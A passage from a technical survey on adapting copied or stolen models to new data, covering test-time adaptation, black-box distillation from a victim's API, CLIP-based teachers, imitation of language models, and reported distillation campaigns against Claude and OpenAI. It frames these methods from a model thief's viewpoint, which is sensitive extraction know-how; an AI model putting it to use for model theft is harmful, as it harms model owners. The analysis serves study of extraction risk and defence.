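| FERPlus → AffectNet | 41.83 | 39.74 | 43.20 |
| FERPlus → RAF-DB | 80.96 | 80.38 | 79.79 |

When models trained on one dataset were moved to another, Tent helped in three of the six cases and T3A in four. When models trained on two datasets were moved to the third, Tent helped in two of the three cases and T3A in none, with T3A losing 5.71 points in its worst case. Turnbull and colleagues suggest that T3A works best when the datasets are least alike. That explains only part of the pattern, because T3A gained 7.54 points from AffectNet to FERPlus but only 1.37 in the opposite direction, although the two datasets are equally dissimilar in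 both cases.

Tent did worse on medical signals. Lee, Pradeepkumar and Sun (2026), in *Test-Time Adaptation for EEG Foundation Models*, tested four large models that classify recordings of the brain's electrical activity. One task was to identify sleep stages from sensors worn in the ear, although the models had originally learned from scalp sensors. Tent lowered the average accuracy per class for all four models, by 0.1 to 6.4 points. T3A raised it for three models, by 2.2 to 4.8 points, and lowered it by 0.5 points for the fourth. Tent did harm even though Lee and colleagues had already trained each model's final classifier on labelled ear recordings from other people in the same dataset.

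T3A's best result was a gain of 18.9 points for one model on seizure detection. But on the task of separating normal from abnormal recordings, every method Lee and colleagues tried made performance worse. They suspect that T3A is steadier because it leaves the feature extractor unchanged, though they did not test this explanation.

### Small batches, sorted inputs and other kinds of normalisation

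Batch statistics are less reliable when batches are small. When Schneider and colleagues ignored the stored statistics, they needed batches of about eight images to do better than the unadapted model, and gains levelled off after 16 to 32. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Adapt in the Wild*, likewise found that Tent did much worse on a network with batch normalisation when batches had fewer than eight images. A clinic that grades one patient at a time would have to wait for more scans or rely partly on the stored statistics. In Guha Majumdar and Saha's tests, Tent's accuracy rose from 83.82% with batches of 32 images to 85.06% with 128, but fell to 84.77% with 512, possibly because larger batches meant fewer updates for the same number of images.

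Normalising a large batch can also remove useful information if its inputs all belong to one class. Suppose a lesion feature is 0 in healthy scans and 4 in diseased ones. In an evenly mixed batch, the mean is 2 and the variance is 4, so normalisation turns these values into −1 and 1. In a batch from a clinic for advanced cases, every value is close to 4, as is the mean, so the normalised values centre on 0. A batch of healthy scans would also centre on 0, so the feature would no longer distinguish a sick group from a healthy one.

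Related inputs often arrive together in practice, for example as successive frames of a video. *ADVMEM* (2025) reports that most test-time methods lose a lot of accuracy when this happens and the domain has also shifted. The size of the effect depends on the task. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) reports a test on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Making neighbouring inputs more likely to share a class hardly changed the accuracy of ETA, which is EATA without its penalty (43.61% and 43.63%). A retina classifier with five grades would probably be more sensitive, since a batch can easily contain only one or two grades.

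Networks without batch normalisation, such as most vision transformers, have no stored statistics to replace. Tent can still adjust their scale and shift parameters, as it did in the tests on faces. Niu and colleagues found that small or unbalanced batches cause fewer problems for such networks, but Tent can still ruin their accuracy when the new data differs greatly from the training data.

### Long streams and collapse

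Tent carries its changes from one batch to the next, so its mistakes can build up. In the worst case, the model *collapses* and gives one or a few answers to nearly every input. Niu and colleagues observed this in a ResNet-50 without batch normalisation as it adapted to noisy ImageNet pictures. The model worked well with moderate noise, and its updates stayed at a steady size. When the noise was severe, the updates grew sharply and then shrank to almost nothing, by which time the model was giving every picture the same label. Its features had already begun to favour certain classes while accuracy was still improving.

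The scales and shifts affect every input, so a change that increases the model's confidence in one class on some images can also raise that class's score on others. More images then receive that label, and later updates reinforce those predictions. Once every prediction is fully confident, entropy is at its minimum and Tent makes no further changes. New inputs therefore cannot correct the model, even if the original shift in the data disappears.

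Collapse may not show up in short tests. Guha Majumdar and Saha saw none over 256 batches, and Tent did slightly better when a type of damage returned. In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) used streams of 7.5 million images, or about 117,000 batches, in which one kind of damage gradually changed into another. The table gives average accuracy in per cent at three levels of difficulty.

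| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| New batch statistics only | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| Tent | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.51 |
| ETA | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.23 |
| RDumb | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

Batch statistics cannot accumulate errors because the model recalculates them for each batch. RDumb uses the same kind of update as ETA but restores the original weights every 1,000 batches. This change alone raised accuracy on the medium stream from 1.1% to 38.9%. The holder of a stolen model can do the same by keeping the original file. If the model is a copy trained to imitate the victim, each reset also restores the copy's imitation errors.

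Fixed resets can come too early or too late, and they discard useful things the model has learned. Lim and colleagues reset the model when its predictions become more concentrated on a few classes than they were recently, and they restore only the layers nearest the output unless the problem is severe. Combined with ROID, another recent method, this approach reached 22.21% on the hard stream, compared with 15.41% for ROID with fixed resets.

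They chose their settings using a small part of a separate hard stream from the same benchmark. A thief or a clinic would seldom have a labelled practice stream that resembled its own future data. In *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms*, Cygert and Sójka (2024) compared ways of choosing settings without test labels and found that some recent methods did worse than older ones under these conditions. Only selection strategies that used a few labelled test inputs or the original training data worked consistently well.

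## Learning from a second model on the new data

Pseudo-labelling and test-time adaptation take their labels from the model that needs repair. If the copied retina classifier consistently mistakes one kind of lesion for another, its own predictions may not reveal the error. A second model can supply better labels if it makes fewer errors on the new scans, or at least different ones. The holder sends the scans to the second model, corrects or discards its less reliable answers, and trains the local model on the labels that remain. As in distillation, the second model is the teacher and the local model is the student.

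The teacher can be the victim model, if its service still answers queries, or a public model trained on general images. The victim was trained to grade retinal scans, but from clinics unlike the new hospital. A public model was trained on many more kinds of image, though few of them may be retinal scans.

### The original model behind an interface

In *black-box adaptation*, someone with new data can send inputs to the original model and read its answers, but cannot see its weights. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation of Black-Box Source Models*, proposed it as a safer way for owners to share their models. An attacker with the weights of a self-driving car's recognition system, for example, could easily design inputs that make the car misjudge traffic signs. Liang, Sheng and colleagues (2024), in *Prototypical Distillation and Debiased Tuning for Black-box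 Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, add that an attacker might use the weights to reconstruct private training images. They also note that source-free methods often need a specially trained original model and a student with the same architecture, while black-box adaptation needs neither.

Black-box adaptation assumes that the teacher's owner permits the queries, but technically it is model extraction with the target data as queries. The student is therefore a copied model, although no thief first trained it on other data. Black-box adaptation also aims to improve on the teacher's behaviour, whereas an extraction attack tries to reproduce it.

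Zhang and colleagues treated the teacher's answers as noisy labels. Their method first trains the student on all the target inputs, then gradually drops those whose labels the student fits worst. It relabels the data with the improved student and repeats. To keep one class from dominating, it divides each class's probability by the square root of that class's total probability over all inputs, then rescales the results to sum to one.

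Suppose the totals for 100 scans are 90 for healthy and 10 for diseased. A scan with probabilities of 0.7 for healthy and 0.3 for diseased would then have about 0.44 and 0.56, so its label would change to diseased. This helps if the teacher labels too many eyes healthy, but, like SHOT's diversity term, it does harm if most eyes really are healthy.

### DINE and its successor

The best-known black-box method is DINE (2021), short for "distill and fine-tune". Liang and colleagues' newer version, ProDDing, works as follows:

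1. Query the teacher once for each target image, and keep the predicted label and its probability. Divide the remaining probability evenly among the other classes. If the teacher gives grade 2 a probability of 0.6, the other four grades get 0.1 each.
2. Use these probabilities to calculate a centroid for each class in the student's features, as SHOT does. Turn each image's distances from the centroids into a second set of probabilities, and average the two sets.
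3. Train the student to predict these averages. After each pass through the data, update them to 70% of their old value plus 30% of the student's current prediction.
4. During the same training, apply SHOT's information maximisation loss. Also train the student so that its prediction for a blend of two images matches the same blend of its predictions for each.
5. Fine-tune the student without the teacher. If it labels a lightly altered image with at least 95% confidence, train it to give a heavily altered version the same label. At this stage, common classes get a head start in the scores, so the student must raise its scores for rare classes further to match their labels.

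Liang and colleagues tested two kinds of interface. One returns only the predicted label and its probability, and the other returns only the label. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the label-only result after the slash. DomainNet here is the full version, with 345 categories in six styles. "SHOT on a student" means that they distilled a student from the teacher and then ran SHOT on it. SEAL is a rival black-box method.

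| Method | Office-31 | Office-Home | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 79.3 | 60.8 | 25.5 |
| SHOT on a student | 87.5 / 86.8 | 69.3 / 67.9 | 31.3 / 31.2 |
| DINE | 87.4 / 85.4 | 70.1 / 67.8 | 30.4 / – |
| SEAL | 87.6 / 84.3 | 71.9 / 66.4 | 31.1 / – |
| ProDDing | 88.8 / 89.1 | 72.5 / 71.6 | 32.6 / 33.3 |

Hiding the weights reduced accuracy only a little. SHOT, which has full access to the original model, reached 88.6% on Office-31 and 71.8% on Office-Home. These scores are slightly below ProDDing's, although ProDDing also benefits from stronger image alterations during training. Hiding the probabilities lowered SEAL's accuracy on Office-Home by 5.5 points, but ProDDing did slightly better without them on two of the three benchmarks. Returning only labels would therefore do little to stop a thief from adapting a service's model this way.

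A less accurate teacher also made the student only slightly less accurate. When Liang and colleagues replaced a teacher that was 60.8% accurate on Office-Home with a smaller one that was 55.2% accurate, ProDDing's accuracy fell only from 72.5% to 71.2%. On the four harder Office-31 tasks, using a teacher about 11 points less accurate lowered the student's accuracy by less than three points.

This tolerance has limits. A teacher trained on rough drawings from an online game classified 3.6% of DomainNet's photographs correctly, and its student reached only 17.4%. Differences in class frequencies between domains can also reduce accuracy. In a version of Office-Home where the common classes in one domain are rare in the other, adapting from product pictures to clip art with DINE lowered average per-class accuracy from 37.1% to 27.5%, while ProDDing raised it to 39.5%.

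### What changes when the target data are the queries

A copy's extra error on new data came partly from the gap between the queries, P_Q, and the target data, P_T. If the thief sends the hospital's scans to the victim, P_Q and P_T are the same. The divergence term in the error bound disappears, leaving

e_T(f̂) ≤ e_T(f) + D_T,

where e_T(f) is still the victim's error on the scans. The thief can now measure the target disagreement, D_T, on scans held back from training, and can usually reduce it by training on more scans.

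If the victim misgrades 20 of every 100 scans and the student disagrees with it on three, the student's error must be between 17% and 23%. To do much better than its teacher, a student has to disagree with it often and usually be right when it does. On Office-Home, the teacher's error averaged 39.2% and the ProDDing student's averaged 27.5%, so the two must have disagreed on at least 11.7% of the images.

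The useful disagreements come mainly from the structure of the target data. Liang and colleagues added ProDDing's parts one at a time on eight tasks where the teacher averaged 54.5%. Distillation alone raised the average to 56.2%. Adding image blending and information maximisation raised it to 60.2%, the centroids to 62.6%, and fine-tuning to 65.0%. Querying the victim removes the errors a copy makes in imitating it, but correcting the victim's own errors still depends on similar scans having the same grade.

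A thief who still has access to the victim model may not need the old copy. Liang and colleagues started their student from a network pretrained on ImageNet. The old copy is another possible starting point, and it might be a better one if its features already separate some lesions, but their experiments did not compare the two.

### Segmentation and point clouds

*Make me an Expert* (Benigmim, Roy and colleagues, 2025) applied label-only distillation to segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel. The main teacher, SAN, is a general model that accepts class names as text, and the student had to segment Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs. The score for each class is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap, divided by the total area they cover together. The overall score is the average over 19 classes.

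Without probabilities, the student cannot discard the teacher's uncertain answers, so Benigmim and colleagues tried to get better answers from the teacher. SAN segmented roads best when they halved the image size, and traffic signs best when they enlarged the image by a factor of 1.75. Their method resizes each part of an image to several scales and passes the results through DINOv2, a public network that also serves as the student's feature extractor. It then queries the teacher at the scale where DINOv2's attention is most concentrated, which usually indicates a clear object.

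The teacher, SAN, scored 46.8% on Cityscapes. A student trained on its ordinary answers scored 48.8%, and choosing the scale raised this to 50.1%. A student trained on true labels scored 64.7%, so most of the teacher's error remained. The teacher almost never identified people riding bicycles or motorcycles, so its student could not learn that class. The teacher scored 0.7% on it, its student 0.0%, and the student trained on true labels 42.9%.

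On ACDC, a collection of street scenes in rain, fog, snow and darkness, the student scored 41.0%, below its teacher's 42.8%. A student that learned from the same teacher on Cityscapes scored 45.1% on ACDC. Benigmim and colleagues suggest that ACDC has too few training images (1,600, compared with 2,975 in Cityscapes) and that bad weather makes the teacher's labels less reliable. Querying the teacher on the target data removes one source of error, but a larger set of clearer images from a similar setting can still be more useful.

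Rai, Jangid and colleagues (2026), in *3D-BBDA*, described a black-box method for point clouds, which record the shape of an object as points in space. It does not train a student. A fixed procedure calculates features for each object, and the original model's labels determine which features to average into a centroid for each class. The method reduces the gap between the centroids and the new features, scores each object by its similarity to the centroids, and combines these scores with the original model's:

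final scores = λ × original scores + (1 − λ) × centroid scores.

On ModelNet-40C, a set of digitally damaged shapes, the original model's error was 35.88% and the centroids' error was 54.45%. Combining them reduced the error to 32.08%, presumably because some of their mistakes were different. The best λ was 0.1, but the two sets of scores are on different scales, so this does not mean that the original model supplied a tenth of the decision.

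Rai and colleagues chose λ for each benchmark using labels, which the holder of a stolen model would not have. However, a fixed λ of 0.1 also reduced the error, by 3.67, 1.06 and 2.76 points on three benchmarks. They also adapted DINE to point clouds, but its error was 46.53%, worse than with no adaptation. Their version of DINE used the same fixed features as their own method, so DINE might have done better with a network that learned its own features.

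### When access ends

These methods depend on the victim's service to different degrees. ProDDing needs one answer from the service for each training image. After that, the student works without the service. If the service closes, the thief keeps the student and the stored answers, but cannot get labels for scans from another new camera or check how often the student still agrees with the victim. 3D-BBDA needs the original model's scores for every object it classifies, so it would stop working if the service closed.

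Someone who later obtains a copy but cannot query the victim can use the copy as the teacher to train a new student with a different architecture. The labels would include the copy's errors in imitating the victim, so a better teacher would have to be a different model.

### A public model as the teacher

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from images and their captions to match pictures with text. To classify a photograph, a user writes a description for each class, such as "a photo of a bicycle", and CLIP selects the closest match. Its accuracy without any training on the task is called its *zero-shot* accuracy.

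DIFO, which *Source-Free Domain Adaptation with Frozen Multimodal Foundation Model* (2023) introduced, uses CLIP to help adapt an ordinary classifier. It alternates between two steps:

1. Keep CLIP's weights fixed, but replace the words "a photo of a" with adjustable numbers. Tune these so that CLIP's predictions and the student's share as much information as possible.
2. Train the student to share more information with the adjusted CLIP, and to favour the two classes that look most likely when the two models' predictions are combined. A further term keeps the student from using only a few classes.

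DIFO measures the information shared by the two models' predictions using *mutual information*, which is high when knowing one model's prediction makes the other's easier to guess. Unlike ordinary distillation, DIFO does not treat CLIP's predictions as the truth, because either model may be wrong on the new data.

*Source-Free Domain Adaptation with Vision-Language Prior* (Tang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes DIFO++, which concentrates on images that remain hard to classify. It finds them by comparing the entropy of the student's current prediction with a running record that starts from the original model's entropy. Replacing the tuned text with a fixed phrase lowered DIFO++'s average accuracy on three benchmarks from 89.3% to 87.7%.

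Tang, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Proxy Denoising for Source-Free Domain Adaptation*, present ProDe, which corrects CLIP's predictions before training on them. For each image, the corrected class scores are

CLIP's scores − ω × (original model's scores − student's current scores),

where ω sets the strength of the correction. The student starts out identical to the original model, so at first there is no correction. Later, CLIP's scores move in the same direction that the student has moved.

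Suppose ω is 1 and CLIP gives a picture scores of 2.0 for "mug" and 1.8 for "bottle". The original model gave it 3 and 1, but the student now gives it 2 and 2. The corrected scores are 2.0 − 1 = 1.0 for "mug" and 1.8 + 1 = 2.8 for "bottle", so the label changes from "mug" to "bottle". If the student's shift towards "bottle" was a mistake, the correction reinforces it. Even so, the correction raised average accuracy on three benchmarks from 88.2% to 89.3%.

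### How much the stolen model adds

CLIP's zero-shot accuracy is a more informative comparison for these methods than SHOT's results, although they look impressive beside SHOT's. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the same version of CLIP throughout. "Simple average" means averaging the predictions of CLIP and the unadapted model, with no training.

| Method | Office-31 | Office-Home | VisDA | DomainNet-126 |
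|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted model | 78.6 | 59.2 | 49.2 | 54.7 |
| SHOT | 88.6 | 71.9 | 82.7 | 68.1 |
| CLIP, zero-shot | 79.8 | 76.1 | 82.9 | 76.3 |
| Simple average | 87.0 | 78.8 | 82.0 | 76.8 |
| DIFO | 92.5 | 83.1 | 90.3 | 80.0 |
| DIFO++ | 92.8 | 84.5 | 90.5 | 81.9 |
| ProDe | 92.6 | 84.5 | 91.0 | 85.0 |

On Office-Home, ProDe improved on the unadapted model by 25.3 points, but CLIP alone was already 16.9 points better. CLIP alone also did at least as well as SHOT on every benchmark except Office-31. Two methods from 2025, Co-learn-V and a version of ViLAaD, reached 79.7% and 80.0% on Office-Home, less than four points above CLIP.

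ProDe's remaining gains over CLIP, between 8.1 and 12.8 points, could come from the original model, the structure of the target data, or both. The original model's contribution seems to vary by dataset. A simple average of the two models' predictions was 7.2 points more accurate than CLIP alone on Office-31, where the models were about equally accurate and evidently made different mistakes. The average was 2.7 points more accurate than CLIP on Office-Home and 0.5 points more accurate on DomainNet-126, but 0.9 points less accurate on VisDA.

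The choice of original model made little difference to accuracy after ProDe. On the photographs in DomainNet-126, models trained on clip art, paintings and sketches started with accuracies of 59.8%, 75.3% and 59.5%, and reached 92.4%, 92.3% and 92.4% after ProDe. On the clip art in Office-Home, the original models ranged from 40.9% to 46.3%, and ProDe raised them to between 72.5% and 72.7%.

Changing CLIP mattered more. ProDe's accuracy on Office-Home rose from 81.1% to 84.5% to 86.9% across three versions of CLIP whose own zero-shot accuracy was 72.1%, 76.1% and 80.1%. Newer public models would probably raise ProDe's accuracy again and leave the stolen model even less to contribute.

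None of these experiments started from a copied model. If a copy behaved similarly, its lower accuracy might hardly matter for everyday objects, but its holder would then have gained little from the theft. One could test this by starting ProDe from a network that had never learned the task and measuring how far accuracy fell.

ProDe's advantage over CLIP also depends on how it trains. When Tang and colleagues replaced mutual information with a loss that trains the student to match the corrected predictions directly, accuracy on Office-Home fell to 72.9%, below CLIP's 76.1%. When ProDe had to adapt to images as they arrived, it reached 76.5%, far above Tent's 61.7% but only 0.4 points above CLIP.

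### Fields that public models know poorly

Benigmim and colleagues warn that a general model's labels may be very noisy for data such as medical images, though they did not test this. Captioned pictures of everyday objects such as bicycles, mugs and desk lamps are common on the web. Retinal scans are much rarer, and few of their captions are likely to state the grade of retinopathy. Even for everyday objects, CLIP's accuracy on Office-Home ranged from 85.5% on photographs to 59.8% on clip art.

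A stolen specialist model could be much more valuable in such a field. Segmentation results hint at this, although both settings involve street scenes. An earlier method, CoRTE, scored 55.5% on Cityscapes with a teacher trained on scenes from a driving game. When Benigmim and colleagues reimplemented CoRTE with SAN as the teacher, it scored 48.4%. They attribute the difference to the game's closer resemblance to Cityscapes, but they had to work without the original code, so other differences may have contributed.

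CLIP cannot classify raw sensor signals directly, but other public models can help with them. In *Black-Box Time-Series Domain Adaptation via Cross-Prompt Foundation Models*, Furqon, Pratama and colleagues (2025) used MOMENT, a model trained on many kinds of measurements over time. The original and adapted models share MOMENT's fixed weights, and each adds its own small set of trained parameters. The owner keeps the original model's set private and provides only that model's answers. Furqon and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on three datasets. MOMENT supplies general features, but the labels come from the original model, so the holder still needs a model already trained for the task.

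For the retina classifier, using CLIP as a teacher could do more harm than good. ProDe relies on CLIP most at the start, when the correction is zero. If CLIP graded scans little better than chance, the first rounds of training would pull a more accurate stolen model towards nearly random labels. DIFO would first tune CLIP's text to match the student, but this cannot help CLIP detect lesions that its fixed image features do not capture. The holder could test for this problem by measuring CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on a public collection of retinal photographs with doctors' grades. A good score would not guarantee good labels at the new hospital, but a score near 20%, which is chance level with equal numbers of each grade, would be a clear reason not to use CLIP.

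## Copied language models on unfamiliar tasks and text

A retina classifier picks one of five grades. A *language model* writes its answer one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the prompt and on everything written so far. The surrogate data for copying such a model are prompts, and the label for each prompt is the victim's whole answer. If x is the prompt and y_1, …, y_n are the tokens of the answer, the thief trains the copy to minimise

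L = −Σ_t log p(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1}).

For models that write out their working before they answer, y contains both a *reasoning trace* and the final answer (*Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning*, 2025).

The target data can differ from the prompts in topic, language, task or required skill. A copy made with English programming questions might have to answer questions about law, reply in Portuguese, summarise a letter instead of answering a question, or solve a problem that needs many more steps.

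Fidelity is also harder to measure, because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) compared pairs of answers by the words they shared. Two ChatGPT answers to the same prompt scored 49.2, so a copy that scored 42.5 against ChatGPT was close to the practical maximum. But two answers can share most of their words and still disagree on an important fact.

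### What imitation taught the copies

Several groups had trained public models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the copies were nearly as good as the original. Gudibande and colleagues tested this claim with three *base models*, general language models that had not yet learned to follow instructions: GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, and two sizes of LLaMA, with 7 and 13 billion.

The researchers collected two sets of imitation data. The broad set combined about 50,000 conversations users had shared online, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a research collection, and 10,000 exchanges from public chat servers. The narrow set contained 6,000 short factual questions and answers that ChatGPT generated from ten examples in Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia.

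Crowd workers rated about 70% of the answers from the best broad copy as good as or better than ChatGPT's. However, the copy scored no higher than its base model on tests of knowledge and programming, and adding more imitation data did not help. The table gives scores on Natural Questions.

| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 17 | 20 |
| Broad set | 10 | 15 |
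| Narrow set | 22 | 27 |
| ChatGPT itself | 31 | 31 |

Training on the narrow set closed 7 of the 11 points between the larger base model and ChatGPT, while training on the broad set widened the gap. Format may explain some of this. The test counts only exact matches, so a model trained to write chatty paragraphs can score lower even when its answers contain the right facts, and one trained on short answers can score higher without learning any facts. Gudibande and colleagues also suspected that the conversational style clashed with the tests.

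The copies had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA also did so 13% of the time before imitation and 81% after training on 150 million tokens. The share of its answers with an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a modest amount of imitation mostly teaches a model to use knowledge it already has, and that a stronger base model helps more than more answers from the victim model.

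Outside the subjects that the prompts cover, a copied language model depends mainly on its own pretraining. This resembles the effect of the backbone on copied image classifiers.

### Whether reasoning traces transfer further

A trace might carry over to new tasks better than an answer. The answer to 17 × 24, 408, is a single fact, but the working (17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, and 340 + 68 = 408) shows a method that applies to other numbers. In the terms used earlier for classifiers, fewer models fit the working than the answer alone.

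Recent evidence for this is encouraging but indirect. *TraceForge* (2026) describes an earlier study in which training on synthetic traces beat training on answers alone, and sometimes beat training on the original traces. Results were weaker on coding, which the study linked to mismatches in style and format. In *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks* (2026), adding traces to final answers helped in 13 of 16 combinations of task and model, by 2.9 percentage points on average. However, the traces were used to write advice for the model without changing its weights.

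*Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation* (2026) trained models to recover the right answer from reasoning that had been cut short, and the gains carried over to benchmarks outside the training data. The gains were largest when the model's reasoning was kept short and nearly vanished when it was allowed to run long. Because each model learned from its own reasoning, the study shows that a learned behavior can transfer between kinds of prompt, but not that a copy can acquire a victim model's wider abilities.

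*Reasoning Like an Economist* (2025) attributes "strategic generalization" to training on economic problems in its subtitle. It used traces from a separate teacher model, which attempted 1,800 questions, and kept only the 868 traces that ended in the correct answer for training. A thief would need to know the answers to filter traces this way. The format of the traces also made it easier to train the model with rewards afterwards, so any wider gain may not come from the traces alone.

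A more direct test would be to train two copies on the same prompts, one on answers and the other on traces, and compare them on tasks the prompts did not cover.

Prompts can differ from the target data if they draw out the right answers. Zhuang (2025), in *AI Model Stealing under Realistic Threat Models*, concludes from the chest X-ray study by Shen and colleagues that altered everyday pictures can replace medical images when a thief copies a medical model. The copy's medical content comes from the victim model's reports. The finding concerns the victim model's own field and does not show how well the copy would work on scans from a new hospital.

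### What the laboratories say others collected

Toner (2026), in testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, noted that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all reported unauthorised distillation of their models by Chinese companies. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to three of them:

- DeepSeek, with over 150,000 exchanges, sought reasoning on varied tasks and had Claude grade answers.
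- Moonshot AI, with over 3.4 million, sought coding, data analysis, computer vision and the use of software tools. It later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces.
- MiniMax, with over 13 million, sought coding and tool use.

The reported numbers then grew quickly. In June, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic had told US senators of nearly 29 million exchanges linked to Alibaba since April. By September, Anthropic was blaming seven companies. Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba and 23 million to Moonshot from May through July, according to *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (EconoTimes, 2026).

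OpenAI made similar accusations against DeepSeek in a February memo to a House committee (Taipei Times, 2026) and against Moonshot on 30 September (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). EconoTimes reported that China's Ministry of Commerce called the US claims "groundless and legally unsound".

Anthropic's figure for Alibaba, if right, is more than a thousand times the size of the broad dataset that Gudibande and colleagues used. They thought broad imitation might work with an enormous and much more varied dataset, so their negative result may not hold at this scale. But the February campaigns concentrated on a few skills, which suggests that any copies would have improved most in those. The number of exchanges is also not enough to tell how much of the text went into training, or how the resulting models perform outside those skills.

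Coverage may also explain a disagreement about safety. Anthropic warns that copied models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, whereas Gudibande and colleagues found that their copies became less toxic and learned to refuse as ChatGPT did. The training data for those copies came from ordinary conversations and probably included refusals, but a set of coding prompts would include few.

### Further training on unlabelled text

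The holder of a copy can continue its pretraining on text from the new field, such as hospital letters or court judgments. The objective is the same as for imitation, except that the tokens now come from the documents:

L = −Σ_t log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}).

If the copy gives the correct next word in a letter a probability of 0.1, the loss for that word is 2.3. Raising the probability to 0.5 lowers the loss to 0.69. The text supplies each correct next word, so the method needs no victim model or labels and avoids the main danger of pseudo-labels.

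More pretraining also addresses the weakness that Gudibande and colleagues identified. If a model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, more pretraining on relevant text should help where more imitation does not. They did not test this on their copied models, so it remains an inference.

However, the text has to contain the knowledge. A thousand unanswered legal questions would teach the copy how people phrase legal questions, but little about the law. Further training could also weaken what the copy learned from the victim, since a model recently trained on thousands of letters may continue a prompt as a letter instead of answering it. Gudibande and colleagues saw the reverse problem when conversational data lowered their models' scores on standard tests. They left open whether mixing in pretraining data would prevent the drop.

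### Rewarding the majority answer

If the holder has only questions, the copy can produce its own training signal. *Reinforcement learning* trains a model by rewarding some of its outputs, and normally someone must know which outputs are correct. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, short for test-time reinforcement learning, replaced the correct answer with the model's most common one:

1. Sample 64 answers to a question from the model.
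2. Extract the final result from each, and let y* be the most frequent.
3. Give each answer y a reward r(y, y*) of 1 if its result matches y*, and 0 otherwise.
4. Adjust the weights, using 32 of the answers, to raise the expected reward, E[r(y, y*)].
5. Repeat, taking new votes from the updated model.

Each model was trained on the questions from one benchmark, without the answers, and then tested on the same questions. AIME, AMC and MATH-500 contain competition mathematics problems, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after training.

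| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA-8B | 51.7 → 69.2 | 81.6 → 88.9 | 89.6 → 90.9 | – |

The last model is the closest to a copy. DeepSeek trained a LLaMA model on the outputs of its own larger model, R1, so the copying was authorised. The copy still gained 17.5 points on AIME, but mathematics was one of R1's strengths, so the subject was probably not unfamiliar to the copy.

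Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on any one of the benchmarks also improved its performance on the others. On MATH-500, the model did almost as well as when Zuo and colleagues trained it with the true answers.

Some of the improvement may come from learning to finish an answer. Before training, a smaller Qwen model got only 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 questions right, compared with 36.3% at medium difficulty. Its answers to the easiest questions averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072. After training, they averaged 624 tokens and 71.2% were correct. A model that runs past the limit on easy questions can probably solve more of them than its score suggests, and voting rewards answers that reach a result. On the hardest questions, accuracy rose by only 16.8 points. Zuo and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to a lack of prior knowledge, which would also be a copy's main problem in a new field.

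### When the vote goes wrong

Take a question with two options and five independent answers from the same model. If each answer has a 60% chance of being right, the chance that at least three are right is

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68.

If each answer has a 40% chance of being right, the vote is right only 32% of the time. Voting helps on questions the model usually gets right and hurts on those it usually gets wrong.

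Repeated training widens the difference. Suppose, for simplicity, that each round of training gives the model the same chance of being right as the last vote had. The 60% question then goes to 68%, 81% and 95% over three rounds, while the 40% question falls to 32%, 19% and 5%. If half the questions started at each level, average accuracy would stay at 50%, but the model would be nearly certain about all of them. Once every sampled answer is the same, all get the same reward, and the rewards no longer change the model. Tent similarly stops learning when all its predictions are fully confident.

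With more than two options, the correct answer wins the vote if it is more common than any other answer. A copy slightly weaker than its victim could therefore produce the wrong winning answer on many questions where the victim's right answer was only narrowly ahead. Unlike in the example, real training uses the same weights for all questions, so learning a method on questions where the vote is right may make the right answer more common on others. In one test, a model's average score after training was more than 20 points higher than the score of its initial votes.

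Zuo and colleagues offer another reason why training can work even when the majority vote is wrong. Wrong answers that differ from the vote still correctly get no reward. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B began training on AIME, the majority was right on only 37% of the questions, but 92% of the rewards were correct. Suppose the true answer is 12 and, of ten samples, three give 15, one gives 12 and the other six each give a different wrong answer. The vote picks 15, but those six correctly get no reward, so six of the ten rewards are correct.

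However, this measure makes the method look better than it is, because the only answer rewarded in the example is wrong. With only two options, a wrong vote makes every reward wrong. This may partly explain the small gains on GPQA, which is multiple choice.

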